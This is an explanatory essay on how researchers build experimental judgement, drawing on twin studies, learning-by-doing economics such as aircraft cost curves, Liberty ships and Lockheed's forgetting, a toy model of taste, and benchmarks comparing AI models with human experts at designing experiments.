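In *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (2014), Miriam Mosing and colleagues studied about 10,500 Swedish twins to test whether practice causes musical ability. Those who had practised more were better at telling rhythms, melodies and pitches apart. But when one identical twin had practised more than the other, both did about equally well. The amount people practised was 40% to 70% heritable. This suggests that the same genes made people both more musical and more inclined to practise. *Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills* reports a similar result for starting age. Identical twins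 started 1.48 years apart on average, and the one who started earlier did no better on these tests.

The tests measured only how well people hear differences. A twin who has practised the piano for ten years will surely play it better than one who never has. *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* reports that scores on these listening tests account for 19% of the variation in musical achievement and 13% of the variation in the ability to move in time. Errors in remembered practice also distort comparisons within pairs more than other comparisons, because identical twins usually practise similar amounts. Mosing's study is good evidence that the correlation between practice and ability is partly genetic, but it does not show that practice fails to improve playing.

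### Do people learn at the same speed?

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues found surprisingly small differences in learning speed in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). They analysed 1.3 million answers that students had given in online courses in mathematics, science and languages. The courses broke each subject into small skills, let students practise each one repeatedly and gave further instruction after mistakes. In simplified form, the model was

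$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + bn$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $n$ is the number of times the student has practised the skill, $a$ is what the student knew at the start, and $b$ is the speed of learning.

Students in the stronger half started at about 75% correct and those in the weaker half at about 55%, but $b$ was close to 0.1 for almost everyone. At that speed, a student who starts at 75% needs about 3 rounds of practice to reach 80%, while one who starts at 55% needs about 12. A teacher who did not know their starting points might think the first student learned four times as fast. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports the same pattern in more than 612,000 student interactions with a college chemistry course. Students with a weaker background in mathematics started further behind but learned at almost the same speed.

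These results seem to contradict the eightfold range among chess masters, but the conditions were very different. Students in the online courses were given exercises and an explanation of each mistake, whereas chess players have to work out much of this for themselves. Koedinger and colleagues also counted rounds of practice rather than minutes, so a student who took twice as long over each question could appear to learn equally fast. Some students may have started ahead because they had learned more from the same lectures and reading, which would itself be a difference in aptitude.

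If good feedback narrows the differences between learners, laboratories could turn more newcomers into competent researchers by explaining why experiments failed. Ericsson and colleagues cite experiments that randomly assigned students to individual tutoring or ordinary lessons. Prior achievement explained about 6% of the variation in results among tutored students, compared with 36% in ordinary classes. Tutoring raised the average student to the level of the top 2% of the ordinary class, although later trials have usually found much smaller gains. Laboratories may find it harder to give such feedback, because tutors already know the right answers and in research often nobody does.

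### Comparing people who are already excellent

In 2025 Arne Güllich and colleagues, including Hambrick and Macnamara, reviewed in *Science* how nearly 35,000 top performers had developed. The performers included Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. In chess, the world's top ten juniors and the later top ten adults overlapped by about 10%. World-class adults had usually improved more slowly at first and had practised a wider range of activities than the best young performers.

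Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied experience helps people find the field that suits them and makes them better at learning later. This is a reason not to hire only people who were outstanding at 20, but early success is still a very good sign. A junior in the world's top ten with a one in ten chance of reaching the adult top ten is far more likely to get there than an ordinary young player.

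Selection can also make early success look like a disadvantage. If some people reach the top because they were good when young, and others because they improved quickly as adults, then anyone at the top who was mediocre when young must have improved quickly. Early skill and later improvement will then be negatively correlated among top performers, even if they are unrelated among people in general.

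The same problem weakens most correlations within highly selected groups. Ericsson and colleagues cite correlations of only about 0.2 between ability tests and career success among scientists, engineers and doctors who had finished their training. They saw this as evidence against the importance of talent. But suppose that the correlation is 0.5 in the whole population, and that a profession admits only people who score in the top 1%. Their scores vary much less than other people's, with a standard deviation about 0.31 times as large. If $r$ is the original correlation and $u$ is this ratio, the correlation within the profession is

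$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}} \approx 0.18$$

Ability explains about 3% of the variation, down from 25%, even though a given difference in ability has as large an effect as before.

The same effect applies to practice. Hambrick and colleagues report that practice explained only 1% of the variation in performance among elite athletes, but Ericsson and Harwell point out that such athletes have all practised a great deal. A frontier laboratory might find that neither test scores nor years of experience predict which of its researchers do best. This finding would not mean that anyone could do the work, because the laboratory hired only people who already had plenty of ability, experience or both. It would still be useful when choosing between equally strong applicants.

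### When experience makes intuition reliable

Experience produces good judgement only under some conditions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who often judge well in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable when a situation contains regular patterns and people get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters can learn the signs that a building is dangerous because similar fires behave in similar ways. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts get much less reliable signals. They may still feel very confident, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

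AI experiments can meet both conditions. A researcher who predicts the results of ten overnight tests a week will check about 500 predictions a year. Someone who only chooses a new project every six months will check two a year, and each result will also depend on colleagues, luck and changes elsewhere in the field. Neel Nanda gives the same reason why researchers are slow to learn how to choose projects.

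More compute gives researchers more feedback, but the feedback helps much less if the results are mostly noise or if researchers look at them without first making a prediction. The tests also have to resemble the decisions researchers will later face. Someone who runs five hundred small tests may become very good at predicting small tests but learn little about which improvements still work at the frontier. Researchers can learn that directly only from near-frontier experiments.

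### How small advantages multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor and later became notorious for racist claims about intelligence, noticed that some scientists published many times as much as others in the same laboratory. In a 1957 paper on research productivity, he suggested that a scientist's output depends on several abilities multiplied together. He listed eight, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and learning from criticism. In symbols,

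$$P = F_1 \times F_2 \times \cdots \times F_8$$

where $P$ is output and each $F$ is one ability. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will produce about 26 times as much, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$.

Researchers in Davidson's survey expected a sixfold gain if everyone matched their company's best employee. In Shockley's model, that employee would need to be only 25% better than the median at each of eight abilities to explain this gain, because $1.25^8 \approx 6.0$. If the same employee were half as good as the median at recognising a worthwhile result, but still 25% better at the other seven abilities, the advantage would fall from 6.0 times to about 2.4 times.

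Luck could produce similar gaps, as could early success that brings more money and better colleagues. Teammates can also make up for one another's weaknesses, so a team's output depends less on each member having every ability. The model works the same way whether people are born with these abilities or learn them, so training that improved all eight by 10% would more than double a researcher's output.

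Compute may be another factor that multiplies a researcher's output. If so, and one researcher produces six times as much as another with the same number of chips, doubling both researchers' chips would add six times as much output for the first as for the second. A laboratory that wants the most progress this year should then give most of its chips to its best researchers, but its newcomers would run fewer experiments and have less chance to become good.

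## Learning by doing, from factories to research

Factory workers also get better at their jobs as a by-product of doing them. Economists have studied this process for decades and call it *learning by doing*.

### The aircraft cost curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane of a given design fell steadily as a factory built more of them. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, gives the rule as

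$$h_N = b\,N^{-1/3}$$

where $h_N$ is the number of hours needed for the $N$th airframe and $b$ is the number needed for the first. If the first takes 100,000 hours, the 8th takes 50,000, the 64th takes 25,000 and the 1,000th takes 10,000. Each doubling of total output cuts the hours by about 20%, so, as Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, puts it, the hundredth plane needs only 80% as much labour as the fiftieth.

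Wright did not call this a learning curve. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that only one of Wright's three explanations was clearly about learning, while the other two could describe the ordinary savings from large-scale production.

The economist Kenneth Arrow made learning part of the theory of economic growth in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Economists had mostly treated technical progress as a trend that continued by itself, and Arrow called such trends "basically a confession of ignorance". He proposed that progress comes from experience. Psychologists had found that people learn by solving new problems and soon learn very little from repeating the same one. Arrow therefore measured experience by all the machinery an economy had ever installed, because each new machine gives people new problems to solve.

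Arrow's version fits AI research better than Wright's. A researcher learns little from running the same small test a thousand times, but each larger cluster allows experiments nobody has tried. If Arrow was right, growing compute gives researchers more to learn as well as more to work with. These two benefits are hard to tell apart, as economists found when they re-examined a famous example.

### Extra machinery that looked like learning

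During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single standard design. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days. The last took about 475,000 hours and 48 days. In 1965 the economist Rapping estimated that each doubling of a yard's total output raised its productivity by 11% to 34%. The Nobel laureate Robert Lucas later praised "the cleanness of the experiment".

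Rapping had no figures for the yards' equipment, so he used the number of berths, where workers assembled the hulls, as a proxy. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found the missing figures in the US National Archives. The berths at Calship and their original equipment accounted for only about a third of what the government invested there. The government approved better welding equipment after the yard had started 19 ships, and larger cranes after it had started 50. Because equipment and cumulative output rose together, Rapping's calculation attributed to experience some of the gains that came from better equipment.

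The ships also differed in quality. The yards paid bonuses for fast work, which encouraged bad welding, and more than a tenth of the ships developed fractures. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. The yard had also started its first ships before the yard itself was finished, so work on them was slow partly because the builders lacked equipment.

Thompson argues that the major investments followed sudden increases in orders, such as the one after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and so were not a result of managers learning from the early ships which equipment to buy. In this 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that almost nothing was left for learning to explain. The version published in 2001 attributed only part of the apparent learning to extra capital. That is easier to believe, because productivity has also risen where equipment hardly changed. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden,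 one of Arrow's examples, output per hour of work grew by about 2% a year for 15 years with no significant new investment.

An AI laboratory whose compute is growing can make Rapping's mistake about its own staff. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows fourfold in a year, its staff stays the same size and it finds twice as many useful improvements. Its managers may conclude that their researchers have become twice as good. But under Greenblatt's formula, four times the compute would have raised progress by 87% with no change in the researchers, so better researchers would account for a further gain of only about 7%. Quality may also suffer, as it did with the cracked hulls, if researchers who run more experiments check each one less carefully and some of their improvements fail at full scale.

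### How firms forget

Linda Argote and Dennis Epple noted in 1990 that some organisations improve enormously with experience while others hardly improve. They suggested several reasons, including staff turnover, knowledge gained from other firms, and what they called organisational forgetting. A firm can lose know-how when people leave, even if no employee forgets anything.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* tested this idea on the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours per plane began to rise, contrary to Wright's rule. Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and a manufacturer that lays people off in a bad year often can't get them back. A union agreement made this worse by giving senior workers first claim on vacant jobs, so one vacancy could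 move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

In Benkard's model, experience is a stock that production adds to and time wears away:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $E_t$ is the firm's experience in month $t$, $q_{t-1}$ is the number of planes it built in the previous month, and $\delta$ is the share of experience that survives each month. Benkard estimated $\delta$ at 0.96, so about 61% survives a year. If a factory built two planes every month, its experience would level off at 50 planes' worth. Slowing to one a month would eventually reduce that to 25, and by Benkard's estimates of learning each plane would then take 54% to 67% more labour.

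Experience also transferred badly between designs. In 1978 Lockheed began to build a shorter version of the TriStar on the same production line. Benkard's estimates imply that only about 70% of the tasks were common to both versions.

Other economists think that firms forget much more slowly. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who attribute much of the rise in Lockheed's costs to strikes and shortages of parts. They found that costs returned to normal soon after strikes, during which managers had kept the production line going. However, they had no direct data on Lockheed's shortages, so they used a proxy. Earlier work on wartime shipyards had suggested that yards lost about a quarter of their knowledge every month. Using better data, Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that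 the loss was much smaller and may have been zero.

It is unclear how quickly factories lose know-how, but the rate probably depends on how many experienced people stay. AI laboratories may lose more than factories do, because their researchers change employers often and much of what they know isn't written down.

### How learning spreads between firms

Firms also learn from each other. Data on seven generations of computer memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 show that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. A firm with nine rivals of its own size would have learned about three times as much from their combined production as from its own. But little of this knowledge carried over from one generation of chips to the next.

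AI laboratories probably learn less from each other's experiments than memory chip makers learned from each other, because laboratories can keep their results secret, whereas anyone can buy a rival's memory chip and take it apart. But laboratories still learn a lot from published methods and from people they hire. If knowledge crosses borders as easily in AI as it did in memory chips, export controls on AI chips limit what Chinese researchers can learn from their own experiments more than what they can learn from American ones.

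### Sourbut's stock of taste

Sourbut thinks research taste builds up through experiments and then goes out of date, which closely resembles Benkard's account of Lockheed's experience. Researchers can learn from other people's experiments as well as their own, and their taste gets worse both when they forget what they learned and when the field moves on. A researcher who knew exactly which changes would help the models of 2023 may have poor instincts about models that reason at length and use tools.

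Curiosity and careful planning are useful in any field, but taste is specific to a field, so a chemist who moves into AI can't yet tell which training runs will be informative. Expert researchers can contribute to new fields, but they almost always spend some time learning the field first.

Sourbut doubts that even a very intelligent researcher can make up for much missing experience by thinking harder about each experiment. In the simplest case, the researcher thinks of many possible experiments and picks the best. If the value of the ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, the best of 100 will be 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. The researcher also needs taste to recognise which idea is best. Sourbut concedes that real reasoning may do better, because people can improve an early idea instead of starting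 again each time.

All this is informed opinion, and Sourbut has no measurements of how quickly taste builds up or fades. But the account is precise enough to write as a formula, which makes its implications easier to see.

### Two imaginary researchers

The numbers here are invented, and the units of taste and output are arbitrary. Suppose that a researcher's taste $T$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = an - fT$$

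where $a$ is the researcher's aptitude, $n$ is the number of experiments they run each year, and $f$ is the yearly rate at which taste fades. Taste stops changing when the gains equal the losses, at $T = an/f$. Yearly output is the number of experiments multiplied by taste, or $nT$.

In this example, $f$ is 0.5, so a researcher who ran no experiments for a year would keep about 61% of their taste, which happens to match Benkard's estimate for Lockheed. Researcher A has twice the aptitude of researcher B, but B works at a richer laboratory and can run three times as many experiments.

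| | Aptitude | Experiments a year | Taste | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| A with B's budget | 2 | 30 | 120 | 3,600 |
| B with A's budget | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

B has better taste than A and produces four and a half times as much. A recruiter who tested both, or read their papers, would choose B, even though A would produce twice as much as B with the same budget. The recruiter therefore can't infer either aptitude or access to experiments from observed skill alone. Someone with a taste of 60 could have an aptitude of 1 and run 30 experiments a year, or have an aptitude of 3 and run 10.

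A would take some time to show this advantage. If A moved to B's laboratory, A's output would triple at once, from 400 to 1,200, because A could run more experiments. It would triple again as A's taste improved, but A would need about seven months to catch up with B's taste and nearly a year and a half to make half of the possible gain. A three-month trial of extra compute would therefore miss most of what researchers could learn from the extra compute.

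### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that researchers learn as much from the thirtieth experiment of the year as from the first. Arrow thought that people learn less and less from repetition, and if that is true here, the result changes. If learning depends on the square root of the number of experiments, A's taste settles at 12.6 and B's at 11.0, so A has slightly better taste despite the smaller budget. Skill reflects aptitude more closely the faster the learning from each extra experiment diminishes. B still produces more, at 329 against 126, because B runs more experiments.

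How quickly researchers learn less from each additional experiment probably depends on what the experiments are. Robert Solow's *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’* combines steady improvement through experience with a separate process of occasional innovations. Each innovation can give people something new to learn. A researcher who has learned nearly everything that small tests of training data can teach may have a great deal to learn when a new type of model appears. But the new model will also make some of the researcher's existing taste out of date, so taste fades faster when there are such innovations.

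More compute doesn't always mean more experiments. If a laboratory's research compute grows fourfold but a near-frontier experiment needs five times as much compute as before, the laboratory can run a fifth fewer of them. In the model, its researchers' taste in such experiments would eventually fall by a fifth as well. They could run many more small experiments, but these would help only if the lessons carried over to large ones.

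Researchers can also learn from experiments they don't run. Suppose A sees the results of 60 experiments by colleagues each year and learns a third as much from each as from A's own, the ratio between firms in the memory-chip data. That teaches A as much as running another 20 experiments, so A's taste rises to 120, the same as with B's budget. A's output rises only to 1,200, because A still has chips for just 10 experiments. Sharing results could train people with little extra compute, but it can't replace the compute needed for the research itself. AI systems might benefit most, since Sourbut points out that copies of the same system could share what they observe directly, without having to put it into words.

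*Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of individuals, found no relation between how quickly people learn and how quickly they forget, so it seems reasonable to give A and B the same rate of fading. How widely aptitude varies matters more. If researchers differ as little in learning speed as the students in Koedinger's online courses did, nearly all the differences in taste will come from access to experiments and from what people knew at the start.

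### Who gets the chips

The model's most serious problem is that it treats the number of experiments as fixed in advance. Laboratories choose who gets compute, and they presumably prefer researchers who already seem good. Skilled researchers would then have run more experiments even if experiments taught them nothing.

Studies of factories have the same problem: falling costs can cause high output as well as result from it, because cheaper products sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer avoided this by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government bought what the war required and cared much less about price. They attribute about half the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time.

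A trend of this kind can look exactly like learning. Clancy imagines that solar panels become 20% cheaper every two years for reasons unrelated to experience. If total production also doubles every two years, costs will fall by 20% with each doubling, as Wright's rule predicts. The number of experiments and the skill of researchers at AI laboratories have probably both grown for years, so a graph of one against the other would be weak evidence that running experiments builds skill.

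Giving chips to researchers who seem good also widens the differences between researchers. If a laboratory lets each researcher run 0.3 experiments a year for every unit of taste, taste in the model changes at a rate of $(0.3a - 0.5)T$. It grows by about 10% a year for someone with an aptitude of 2 and shrinks by about 18% a year for someone with an aptitude of 1. If the two started with equal taste, the first would have about four and a half times as much as the second after five years, despite having only twice the aptitude. Luck could have a similar effect. If two newcomers were equally able, the one whose first experiments happened to succeed would get more chips, and running more experiments would then give that person better taste.

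A laboratory would need a natural experiment to measure how much researchers learn from running experiments. OpenAI's security restriction on its Astra models was one, but it lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to show much learning. A data centre delay that left one team short of chips for a year would be more informative.

### Who pays for training

Even if a laboratory knew that running experiments made its researchers better, it might not want to pay for the experiments, because the researchers can leave. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from firm-specific training, which does so only at the firm that provides it. A firm that pays for general training must then match what rivals would offer the trained worker, so it can't get its money back. Becker concluded that workers pay for general training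 by accepting low wages while they learn. Firms are more willing to pay for specific training, because other firms won't pay the worker more for having it.

Most of what researchers learn from a large training run seems to be general in this sense, at least among the few companies that train such models. Knowing which methods fail at scale is valuable to every rival, although knowledge of how a laboratory's own code works is specific to it. Benkard similarly treats the amount of experience that transfers between products or firms as a measure of how specific it is.

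Becker's solution, in which workers pay for their training by accepting lower wages, doesn't work well when training is this expensive. Suppose a newcomer uses $2 million of compute in a year on experiments half as valuable as those an experienced colleague would have run on the same chips. The training has cost the laboratory $1 million. Even if the newcomer gave up a whole year's salary of $350,000, that would cover only about a third of the cost. The laboratory is often safer giving the chips to someone experienced or hiring a person whom a rival has already trained. If every laboratory does this, the field as a whole trains too few people.

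Laboratories do train some newcomers, partly because the newcomers' experiments produce useful results as well as skill. Rivals can't easily tell which junior researchers have become good, so they may not bid for all of them. Stock that employees receive over several years gives them a reason to stay. The fading of knowledge also helps a little, because what a departing researcher knows loses value unless the new employer also provides plenty of experiments.

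The flow of experienced staff out of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba suggests that these protections are incomplete. In Becker's terms, that is an argument for governments to pay for training that companies won't. A public cluster could give many people their first few hundred experiments, and no company would lose money if they later changed jobs. But unless governments built clusters as large as the companies' own, people who trained on them would still depend on a company to learn which results hold at the frontier.

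## Controlled tests of experimental judgement

A government that paid for newcomers' first few hundred experiments would want to know whether those experiments had made them better researchers. Careers, prizes and pay are poor measures because they also depend on reputation, luck and how many chips an employer has. A controlled test removes most of these influences by giving every researcher the same problem, compute and coding help. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published such a test, *TasteVal*, in October 2026. They built it to evaluate AI models but also recruited 24 human experts, so it directly compares the research taste of people and machines.

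### Separating judgement from coding

The eight tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and making a model resist malicious prompts. The person or AI model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI system, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last up to 120 hours overall.

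Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published one they hadn't used. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, to train a very small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text four to five times. The researcher then has to decide whether to test less repetition, stricter spam filtering or something else, and whether any improvement is large enough to trust.

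Automated monitors reject any description so vague that the coding system would have to make research decisions. They also reject any report from the coding system that contains research advice. The researcher sees a score after each experiment, but the final result depends on hidden test data. Separating research from coding doesn't seem to reduce models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code.

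The human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting, and none were allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

### Skill measured in chip-hours

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is how many times less experimental compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so *TasteVal* compares them at the final score of the weaker one, $s$:

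$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

For the stronger attempt, $C(s)$ is the number of chip-hours it had used when it first reached $s$. For the weaker attempt, $C(s)$ is the whole budget of 40 chip-hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 chip-hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert had passed the model's final score after 10 chip-hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Most models made six attempts at each task. A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1.

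This measure puts skill and compute in the same unit. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets as far in 20 chip-hours as the baseline expert does in 40. In a production function, a multiplier of $m$ turns experimental compute $K$ into $mK$. Under Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 2.3 would make progress about 45% faster, as would 2.3 times as much research compute.

The measure covers only experiments that run one after another on a single chip. A laboratory with twice as many chips can run more experiments at once, but it must wait just as long for the results it needs to design the next round. A multiplier of 2 therefore means that the work takes half the time on the same hardware, which doesn't imply that a laboratory could keep to the original schedule with half as many chips.

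Direct comparison with the experts also fails for models much better or worse than them. A model that never matches an expert's first score gets the same multiplier however bad it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results using models that overlap with both references. The conversion ratios differ by up to ninefold between tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

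### People and models on the same tasks

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human attempt on each task | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
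| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute. The comparison favours the humans, because each model's figure is an average, while the human baseline is the best of about three attempts per task and so is better than an ordinary expert would have done.

The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures differ because extra compute usually improves a score less and less. If each doubling of compute raises the score by 10%, someone whose score is 21% higher at every stage needs only a quarter of the compute to reach the same result. The multiplier better measures how far skill can replace compute, but its rapid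 growth doesn't mean the models' solutions are becoming twice as good every three months.

The human experts' results varied widely, which could reflect large differences in aptitude, previous work on similar problems, or luck. The test can't separate these explanations, because each human attempt was a single run and nobody measured how the experts had acquired their skill. A test of human aptitude would have to give the same people several tasks, let them run equal numbers of experiments for a year, and then test them again.

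### What the strongest experts did differently

In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake a chance result for a real improvement.

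The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. The best human attempts involved about 49 proposed experiments each, with more than five cancelled early, compared with about 24 and fewer than one for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled an experiment only because of a fault in the code, while people also cancelled when an idea looked unpromising. People also monitored the work more closely, asking a median of 28 questions about the coding system's progress.

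A mentor could teach these habits, but they were not enough to keep the experts ahead of Opus 5.5, so the newest models must have other strengths that outweigh their poor handling of noise.

Neither people nor models produced a solution with a major component that was new to the literature. An AI system with web access compared 540 of the models' chosen solutions with published work and classified them all as known recipes, combinations of known methods or modifications of known methods. About 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts contained no new major component either. Of the human solutions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified them. The lack of invention may therefore reflect what anyone can do in 40 chip-hours more than a limit peculiar to AI.

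### Can thinking replace experiments?

Sourbut doubts that thinking harder can make up for much missing experience. *TasteVal* partly tests this by varying how long the same model thinks. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest thinking setting to 1.29 at its highest. In another version, the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It then often made numerical predictions, set conditions for stopping a run early and searched more of the literature.

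On the six tasks in this comparison, the extra thinking made the model 1.38 times as efficient with compute and raised the total cost by 53%. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the estimate is right, the model could get the same result with about 29 chip-hours instead of 40. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, this saves about $28, while the extra thinking costs roughly $140.

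That is not worth it on one cheap chip, but for a near-frontier experiment costing millions of dollars, even a small saving would pay for a great deal of thinking. Nobody has shown that thinking saves as large a share of compute at that scale, where researchers have fewer earlier results to reason from.

A researcher who could predict every result would need no experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and randomness in training prevents the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of that gap. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of it until about 2030, so for now even researchers with good judgement have to run many experiments.

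### Judging proposals

AI models look weaker in tests that don't involve experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

An AI model wrote the 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers' first preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. The final benchmark has just 92 pairs of proposals, in which a confident researcher scored one proposal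 at least two points above the other.

With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Part of the gap may therefore come from a correctable bias rather than a general lack of judgement.

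Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures whether a model agrees with researchers, not whether the researchers were right. A model would lose a point for recognising a good idea that they had overlooked.

### Learning taste from publication records

Other tests use the published record instead of a panel's opinions. Parv Mahajan and colleagues' TastyBench, from December 2025, tests research taste by having models rank completed papers. Such tests take little work because the papers already exist, but they cover only finished research, whereas a researcher has to choose a project before knowing how it will turn out.

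Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, went further and trained models on the record. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and theory, and asked people and models to guess which of four tiers of journal had accepted each one. Guessing would give 25%. On 120 pitches in management research, the results were:

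| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on publication outcomes | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading general-purpose models | 31.1% |

Training the small model, which had 4 billion parameters, took about one hour on a single chip and used 4,479 pitches labelled with their outcomes. Similarly trained models in seven other social sciences also beat chance easily, and the best score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, training the models to reason step by step worked less well than training them directly on the outcomes.

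Reviewers agree very little with each other, so a person may get only a noisy picture of what their field values over one career. Gong and colleagues argue that thousands of past decisions contain a clearer pattern, which a model can learn even though no reviewer can write it down. Training a model on those decisions looks like a way to pass on tacit knowledge without an apprenticeship.

But a journal's standing is a poor measure of whether an idea is true or useful, and the model may have learned which topics are fashionable. Editors also normally see a paper's methods or results before judging it, and the expert vote combined only about three opinions per pitch. The study is good evidence that models can learn a profession's preferences from records, but much weaker evidence that they can learn to make discoveries that way.

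### Why the results disagree

The two tests gave different results even for the same model. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.29 on *TasteVal*, ahead of the best human attempts, but did no better than chance at judging safety proposals in the test by Baig and colleagues. The tests require different skills. In *TasteVal*, a model proposes about 20 experiments and sees a score after most of them, so it can recover from a bad idea. In the test by Baig and colleagues, it has to choose between two plans without seeing any results.

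Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition fit this pattern well. Models did well when they got quick, clear feedback during the task or had trained on thousands of examples with known outcomes, and badly when they had neither. A few examples of the safety researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

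Jaffe and Sherburn tested the importance of feedback more directly by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so they might have struggled too. But frontier research often has no clear score, and a researcher may first have to work out what to measure.

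Even with these limits, the results count against the strongest form of the apprenticeship view. Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, but Opus 5.5 outperformed experts at designing experiments without having had a laboratory career. It learned from an enormous written record and from training, which may have included practice on similar problems. Some research taste can evidently be learned this way. Experience may still be necessary, but much of it can come from other people, and a company has to pay to train the model only once before making as many copies as it can run.

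### Copied skill and scarce chips

An average human attempt on *TasteVal* cost $9,123, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Both totals include about $100 for forty hours on the chip. This experimental compute made up about 1% of the cost of a human attempt but 35% of the cost of an AI one, and most of the remaining AI cost was also for computing. When research skill can be copied this cheaply, chips become scarce relative to researchers.

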